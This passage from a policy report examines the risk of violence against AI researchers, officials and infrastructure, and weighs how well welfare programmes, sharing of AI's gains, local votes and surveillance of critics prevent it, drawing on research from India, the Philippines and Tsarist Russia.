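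People who attack researchers usually object to the research itself. Kaczynski targeted computer scientists and geneticists, and Lubrano attributes the killing of a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico in 2011 to an eco-extremist network. Universities, including professors who experimented on animals, made up 21% of the Animal Liberation Front's targets. A scientist on an ordinary salary is a poor symbol of unequal gains, though some AI researchers now earn millions of dollars a year. Fear of extinction is the AI grievance that points most directly to researchers, because a person who believes AI research will kill everyone may want to stop the people doing it.

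### Local officials

A council's vote on a data centre is public, and a single member may decide it. The Counter Extremism Project points out that the AI company may be far away, while the council member who approved the rezoning lives nearby. The accountability gap arises when people cannot work out who is responsible for AI, but an angry resident can easily tell who voted for a data centre.

Complaints against officials are mostly about local costs and being overruled. An unfair split of costs and benefits therefore matters more in attacks on officials than in attacks on researchers or power lines. But residents can also vote officials out, as they did in Festus, Missouri. The attack on the Indianapolis councillor's home is the only known attack of its kind.

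Threats are much more likely than attacks. Town council members usually serve part-time for little pay, so a few threats may be enough to convince them the job isn't worth having. If officials resign or stop holding open meetings, residents lose a peaceful way to object.

### Does guarding one target move attacks to another?

The Counter Extremism Project repeats a common warning that attackers may turn to less protected targets as companies protect their executives and large sites. It offers no evidence that this has happened with AI. The warning assumes that attackers want to hit something connected with AI and don't much care what it is.

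The best evidence for substitution comes from international terrorism. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that hijackings fell after airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. After American embassies strengthened their security, attacks on them fell, but assassinations of officials elsewhere rose. The attackers were mostly organised groups that could plan several kinds of attack, and other changes in the same years may have contributed to these shifts.

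Research on ordinary crime is more reassuring. In 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras. Crime moved elsewhere in 26% of the comparisons they examined, and in 27% it fell in places or forms that the measures did not cover. Where crime did move, the increase was usually smaller than the reduction. Many offenders evidently give up when the crime they planned becomes harder, but people with a political cause may give up less readily than burglars.

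Attackers with a cause also have fewer targets they would accept as substitutes. New and existing homes made up 41% of the Earth Liberation Front's targets and none of the Animal Liberation Front's, while fur and leather companies made up 17% of the Animal Liberation Front's and none of the Earth Liberation Front's. The contrast is partly due to labelling, because more than half of the convicted offenders had links to both groups and could claim an attack under whichever name suited the target. Even so, they kept to targets they objected to. *Terrorist and Non-Terrorist Criminal Attacks by Radical Environmental and Animal Rights Groups* (Carson, LaFree and Dugan, 2012) also found in interviews that activists seemed to weigh the pros and cons of illegal protest carefully. Extra security could therefore lead some people to choose another target and others to do nothing.

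Substitution is most plausible when several targets fit the same grievance. A person who wants to stop all AI development could switch from an executive to a laboratory. A resident furious about one data centre has little reason to attack an executive in another state, even a poorly guarded one. The councillor in the Indianapolis case had just supported a data centre, so substitution isn't needed to explain that case either.

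Security would usually reduce the total number of attacks even if some attackers switched to other targets. If guards prevented ten attacks on executives and three of the attackers chose another target, there would be seven fewer attacks. Those three attacks could still do more harm than the ten would have done, so counting attacks is not enough to judge whether security works.

### Likely attacks and harmful ones

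Damage to property is much more likely than death. In Miller's data, 93% of infrastructure attacks with a known death toll killed nobody, compared with 82% of attacks on other targets. None of the 109 attacks on energy targets killed anyone. The 239 arsons and bombings by the Earth Liberation Front and Animal Liberation Front caused no deaths either, though 42% did substantial or very substantial damage.

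Average death tolls don't show how deadly the rare worst attacks are. The Oklahoma City bombing and the attacks of 11 September 2001 caused 89% of terrorism deaths in the United States from 1970 to 2015.

Sabotage usually harms only property, but power cuts are the main exception. The Cannes attack cut off about 160,000 homes, according to Lubrano, and the people living there had no say over what nearby factories made. People who depend on electric heating or medical equipment are in the most danger, and poor households can least afford to replace spoiled food or pay for a hotel. An attack carried out on behalf of people harmed by technology can therefore hurt some of them.

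In December 2022, gunfire damaged the grid in Moore County, North Carolina, and left about 45,000 customers without power. The culprits and their motive are still unknown. Nobody was shot, but an elderly woman died after her oxygen machine lost power, and a medical examiner ruled her death a homicide.

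## Policy evaluations: whether sharing gains or giving people a say reduces violence

If unequal gains lead to violence, sharing them more evenly should reduce it. No government has yet shared AI gains widely enough for anyone to measure the effect, so the evidence comes from welfare states, anti-poverty programmes and political reforms. Several of these seem to have reduced violence, but a few increased it.

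### Welfare spending

In *On Welfare and Terror*, Burgoon (2006) argued that welfare programmes reduce terrorism by lowering poverty, insecurity and inequality. Countries with more generous welfare had fewer terrorist attacks, and their citizens carried out fewer transnational ones. But generous countries differ from others in many ways, and Crenshaw, Robison and Jenkins criticised both Burgoon's reasoning and his statistics.

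Krieger and Meierrieks (2010), in *Terrorism in the Worlds of Welfare Capitalism*, looked for the effect in a more similar group of countries, 15 in Western Europe, from 1980 to 2003. They counted domestic attacks, many of them by left-wing and ethnic nationalist groups. The table converts their estimates into the change in domestic attacks that followed when a country spent an extra 1% of national income on a given programme.

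| Programme | Average spending (% of national income) | Change in attacks the next year |
|---|---|---|
| All social spending | 22.1 | 8% fewer |
| Health | 5.6 | 51% fewer |
| Unemployment benefits | 1.6 | 19% fewer |
| Training and job schemes | 0.9 | 48% fewer |
| Old age | 7.5 | No clear change |
| Housing | 0.4 | No clear change |

The paper calls these effects moderate, but halving terrorism would be a huge effect for a one-point rise in health spending. It is more likely that countries that spent more on health were also changing in other ways that reduced attacks. The differences between programmes are more believable than the sizes of the effects, since job schemes reach the young men who commit most terrorism and pensions don't. Social spending made no difference to attacks imported from abroad, which fits poorly with Burgoon's results on transnational terrorism.

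Research on civil conflict has produced similar findings. In *Can states buy peace?*, Taydas and Peksen (2012) compared countries from 1975 to 2005 and found that conflicts were less likely to start where governments spent more on education, health and social security. They found no such link for total public spending or military spending. Justino and Martorano (2018) found that welfare spending reduced conflict in 12 Latin American countries between 1970 and 2010, especially where inequality fell and people came to trust each other and their institutions more.

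Reverse causation could explain the results of all four studies, and also the later finding that countries which redistribute more have fewer attacks, because a government at peace can afford more teachers and nurses. Better evidence comes from programmes whose timing or location did not depend much on how violent a place was.

### Guaranteed work in India

Maoist guerrillas have fought the Indian state for decades, mostly in poor rural districts. When the monsoon failed there, harvests and wages fell and violence increased. India then introduced a scheme that guarantees rural households 100 days of work a year at the minimum wage.

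Fetzer (2020), in *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict?*, compared the link between rainfall and violence in each district before and after the scheme began. Neither rebels nor officials control the rain, so dry years serve as a natural experiment in lost income. Fetzer explains in IGC's *Can workfare programmes moderate violence?* that the link disappeared after the scheme arrived. A police offensive might have reduced total violence, but it would not easily explain why dry years stopped being more violent than wet ones. The Century Foundation puts the drop in conflict at 30% to 50% and reports that it took two years to appear.

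*(When) Do Anti-Poverty Programs Reduce Violence?* found a large long-run fall in Maoist violence, but overwhelmingly in districts whose local governments could already run the scheme. Violence seems to have risen at first in some places. Villagers who now had a reason to side with the government probably told the police more about the rebels, which led to more police raids and more rebel attacks on civilians.

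India's scheme protected poor people from a sudden loss but did not limit how rich others were. Its success therefore supports the idea that people fight when their own living standards fall, but not the idea that they fight because others become richer. The nearest equivalent for AI would be generous unemployment insurance or guaranteed jobs. Such a policy could reduce violence even if AI's owners kept most of their profits, although a minimum-wage job would do little to ease a translator's sense of having lost a profession.

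### Cash and construction in the Philippines

Two anti-poverty programmes in the Philippines had opposite effects on the same insurgencies. The government has fought communist and Islamist rebels for decades, and the army records every clash by village.

*Conditional Cash Transfers, Civil Conflict and Insurgent Influence* (Crost, Felter and Johnston, 2014) uses a World Bank experiment in 130 villages. A randomly chosen half of the villages began receiving money in 2009, and the other half waited until 2011. Poor families got about $200 to $370 a year if their children went to school and were vaccinated. Slightly more than half of households qualified.

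Villages with the payments had 0.10 to 0.12 fewer violent incidents a year than those without. (The paper's text gives the reduction as 1.2 to 1.4, which must be a mistake, because these villages had averaged only about 0.1 incidents a year.) Across 65 villages, the reduction comes to seven or eight incidents a year. It was about twice as large in the first year as in the second, though chance could explain the difference. The army also judged that rebels had less influence in the villages with payments.

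The payments may have made people friendlier to the government, or given them more to lose by joining the rebels. An official told the researchers that wives in one province had pressed their husbands to hand in their guns for fear of losing the payments. The rebels may also have gone elsewhere. The draft found no sign of this, but the published version of *Conditional Cash Transfers, Civil Conflict, and Insurgent Influence* says that some attacks may have moved to the villages without payments. That would exaggerate the benefit, because those villages were the comparison group.

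The other programme paid for small building projects, which villagers chose at public meetings. Only the poorest quarter of municipalities in each province qualified, so *Aid Under Fire* (Crost, Felter and Johnston, 2012) compared municipalities just poor enough to qualify with others that narrowly missed out. Those that qualified suffered 0.07 to 0.11 more casualties a month, a very large increase given the sample average of 0.078. If the effect was the same everywhere, the programme caused 470 to 720 extra casualties over three years.

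Most of the extra violence came during the six months of preparation, before any building money had arrived. Rebels started most of it, and soldiers and police suffered most of the casualties. Policy Matters' *Giving Aid to Conflict-Affected Regions Can Backfire* reports that criminal gangs did not become more violent, which suggests that the attackers were not mainly after the money. The published version, *Aid under Fire* (Crost, Felter and Johnston, 2014), concludes that rebels probably wanted to sabotage a programme that would have made the government popular.

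One government department ran both programmes, in similar regions and at about the same time, so their effects probably differed because of how the help arrived. Rebels can attack a building site or a public meeting more easily than a payment into somebody's bank account. Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian found that American food aid, which travels in lorries that armed groups can loot, also increased conflict.

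The risk from local AI payments is much smaller because no American county has a rebel army that fears losing supporters to a community grant. The contrast is still a reason to prefer a rebate on everyone's electricity bill to a new sports hall named after the data-centre company.

### When reform disappoints

Franc and Pavlović found that discrimination and a lack of rights predicted radical opinions more consistently than economic inequality did, so giving people more rights or more say might reduce violence as much as paying them would. But a reform can also provoke the people it is meant to help.

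In 1861 Tsar Alexander II freed more than 20 million Russian serfs, partly to prevent a revolt. Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen (2015), in *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?*, collected records of peasant disturbances across the nineteenth century and found that unrest among the former serfs increased sharply after emancipation. They compared this change with the change among other peasants, whose own reforms came at different times. A bad harvest or a new tsar should have affected both groups, so an extra rise among the former serfs suggests that emancipation caused it.

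The terms of emancipation explain much of the anger. Peasants gained their personal freedom at once, but they had to pay for their land over decades, and many got less of it than they had farmed as serfs. The government relied on local landowners, who stood to lose from the reform, to carry it out. Finkel and Gehlbach argue in a later book that weak states often have to depend on such people.

Finkel and Gehlbach model this in *The Tocqueville Paradox*. In their model, people treat a reform as a contract and compare what they receive with what the government promised. Suppose a cautious law promises each family five acres and landowners hand over four, while a bolder law promises ten and landowners hand over six. Families get two more acres under the bolder law, but they are four acres short of the promise instead of one, so in the model they are more likely to rebel.

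Emancipation gave serfs freedom and land but no say in the terms, so it is better evidence about broken promises than about political voice. The evidence on voice comes mainly from comparing countries. *Coercion, Co-optation, or Cooperation?*, which covers 1961 to 2004, found that trustworthy institutions and spending on public goods predicted civil peace better than a state's capacity for coercion did. Studies of democracy and terrorism disagree more, probably because democracy gives opponents legal ways to win but also leaves violent ones freer to organise. Abadie's half-free countries, which had the highest terrorism risk, may include many where people were told they had a say and then found that it counted for little.

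### What each AI proposal would fix

Proposals to spread AI gains answer different complaints.

| Proposal | How it would work | Complaint it would meet | Complaint it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | AI firms promise in advance to give away part of any extreme profits | Concentrated wealth | Firms' power over everyone else |
| Public fund | A government buys or receives shares in AI companies and pays everyone a dividend | Concentrated wealth | Loss of a career |
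| Tax on AI | A tax on revenue, profits or computing pays for benefits, training or jobs | Lost income, if the money reaches those who lost it | Loss of status and purpose |
| Payments to host communities | Neighbours of a data centre get cash, lower bills or better services | Local costs | Objections to AI itself |
| Charges for grid upgrades | Data centres pay for the power lines and other equipment they need | Higher electricity bills | Water, noise and loss of land |

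People who work on national security are also interested in such measures. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists countering the disruption from rapid automation as one way a government can keep its country politically stable.

The windfall clause is the most precisely specified of these. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested a schedule in 2019 under which a firm would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of the world economy, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on profits above 10%. In their example, a firm earning $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion would owe $488 billion a year. Unlike most tax revenue, the money could go to people in countries with no AI companies.

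The clause would hardly affect today's profits, however. Nvidia is making a profit of about $261 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate, and the world economy is worth roughly $120 trillion. If Nvidia had signed, it would owe about $1.4 billion, or half a percent of its profit, so very little money would reach people who are angry about AI wealth in 2026.

A tax could start sooner, but who receives the money matters more than how much it raises. A 3% tax on Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate, would raise about $2 billion a year. That is $8 for every American adult, or $10,000 each for 200,000 people who had lost work to AI. The evidence from India and the Philippines favours paying the smaller group, since both programmes gave poor households enough to change what they could afford. But a government would have to decide who had lost work because of AI, which economists with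 millions of payroll records still find hard. Paying benefits to anyone who loses a job, for any reason, would avoid this problem.

Charging large electricity users for grid upgrades would address one of the most common complaints about data centres. The Soufan Center describes a bill in Congress that would have state utilities consider making these users pay for the upgrades they require, so that households don't. The bill would not oblige utilities to adopt the charge. Nor would the charge help the Georgia family facing the forced sale of its home for a power line, since the line would take the same route whoever paid for it.

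Only three of the ten attacks and plots over AI since 2025 had a stated or likely motive that money might address, either concentrated wealth or local costs. Sharing the gains could therefore do more to prevent kinds of violence that AI has not yet provoked, such as riots after mass layoffs, than to prevent more attacks like these.

The Russian case suggests that a government may cause more resentment by promising everyone a share of AI's gains and then sending each person $8 than by promising nothing.

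### Moratoriums, local votes and the 2026 elections

Opponents of data centres in the United States can often stop construction instead of waiting for a share of the gains. New York's moratorium on the largest data centres, Monterey Park residents' vote for a permanent ban, and the removal of four council members in Festus all came through ordinary politics. Supporters of New York's moratorium presented it as a way to hold down electricity bills and protect the environment. Michigan politicians are attempting something similar, according to The Soufan Center, and Danish legislators have introduced a bill to reduce data centres' priority access to the grid.

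These victories came alongside hundreds of peaceful protests and very few attacks, as one would expect if angry people use legal channels instead of violence. This isn't proof, because people in places with responsive councils may be less inclined to violence anyway. The attack on the Indianapolis councillor's home also happened in a country with many such channels.

Amsterdam has banned new data centres and extensions until at least 2030, yet in November 2026 it had the largest confrontation over AI so far, at a Microsoft site where construction was already under way. The ban covers only future projects, so it did not address objections to this one. The protesters also opposed capitalism and militarism, which are beyond a city council's control.

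AI became a national election issue in the US midterms of November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI decided few contests apart from some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, and those that favoured stricter safety rules did well.

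So people with complaints about AI now have reason to think voting works, at least for slowing data centre construction and perhaps for regulation. Transformer says strong AI laws are much more likely than before, but President Trump would still have to sign them. If the new Congress holds hearings and passes nothing, voters who expected action could be more frustrated than before the election. Workers have also gained less from voting so far than people who live near data centres.

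### Monitoring AI's opponents

Police forces and AI companies have begun to watch people who oppose AI. In December 2025 a police intelligence centre in Philadelphia warned other forces that violent extremists were probably interested in attacking AI data centres. Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained the bulletin and reported on it in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*. The police acknowledged that they had no specific information about plans to attack local sites, but noted that three planned data centres could attract protests. Their evidence included a post about burning data centres down, a Facebook meme and references to a fictional revolt against machines in the novel *Dune*. They also listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as a sign of danger, although the First Amendment of the US constitution protects speech and protest.

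Companies have a more direct reason to worry, since someone has already attacked the home of one AI chief executive. Anthropic says in a job advertisement that its security team monitors social media and other sources to protect the company's people, assets, operations and reputation. Reputation is an odd item on that list, because a critic can damage it without threatening anybody. The reporter Daniel Boguslaw found that another of the company's advertisements listed activism with terrorism and crime among the threats a new employee would track. Anthropic did not respond to his request for comment, but it had earlier told the Wall Street Journal that following worrying behaviour over time lets it notice escalation early.

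The man accused of attacking the OpenAI chief executive's home had written increasingly extreme posts, and the Journal reported that Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several people who were later involved in incidents. But that doesn't show how many harmless people they were also tracking, and attackers are so rare that even an accurate screening method would mostly flag harmless people. Companies may also report too many people. A legal expert quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* argued that the more the public hates AI companies, the more pressure they face to give names to the police, including names of people who don't belong on any list.

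In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor apologised after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on lawful groups, including opponents of gas drilling. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, told Sledge and Biddle that objections to data centres are "legitimate, popular political concerns". Boguslaw fears that officials could treat opponents of data centres as extremists, particularly if the government classes AI as critical infrastructure.

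Monitoring could also make violence more likely. Veilleux-Lepage argues that people become dangerous when they conclude that they have no legal remedy, and a resident who learns that speaking at a meeting put her in a police bulletin has some reason to conclude that. Nobody has measured whether this happens with AI. Piazza found more terrorism where repression was getting worse, but reading public posts is much less severe than jailing dissidents. The risk also depends on whom the police and companies watch. They can follow up a death threat without discouraging legitimate participation, but keeping files on people who attend planning meetings discourages them from going, and those meetings have so far given them an alternative to violence.
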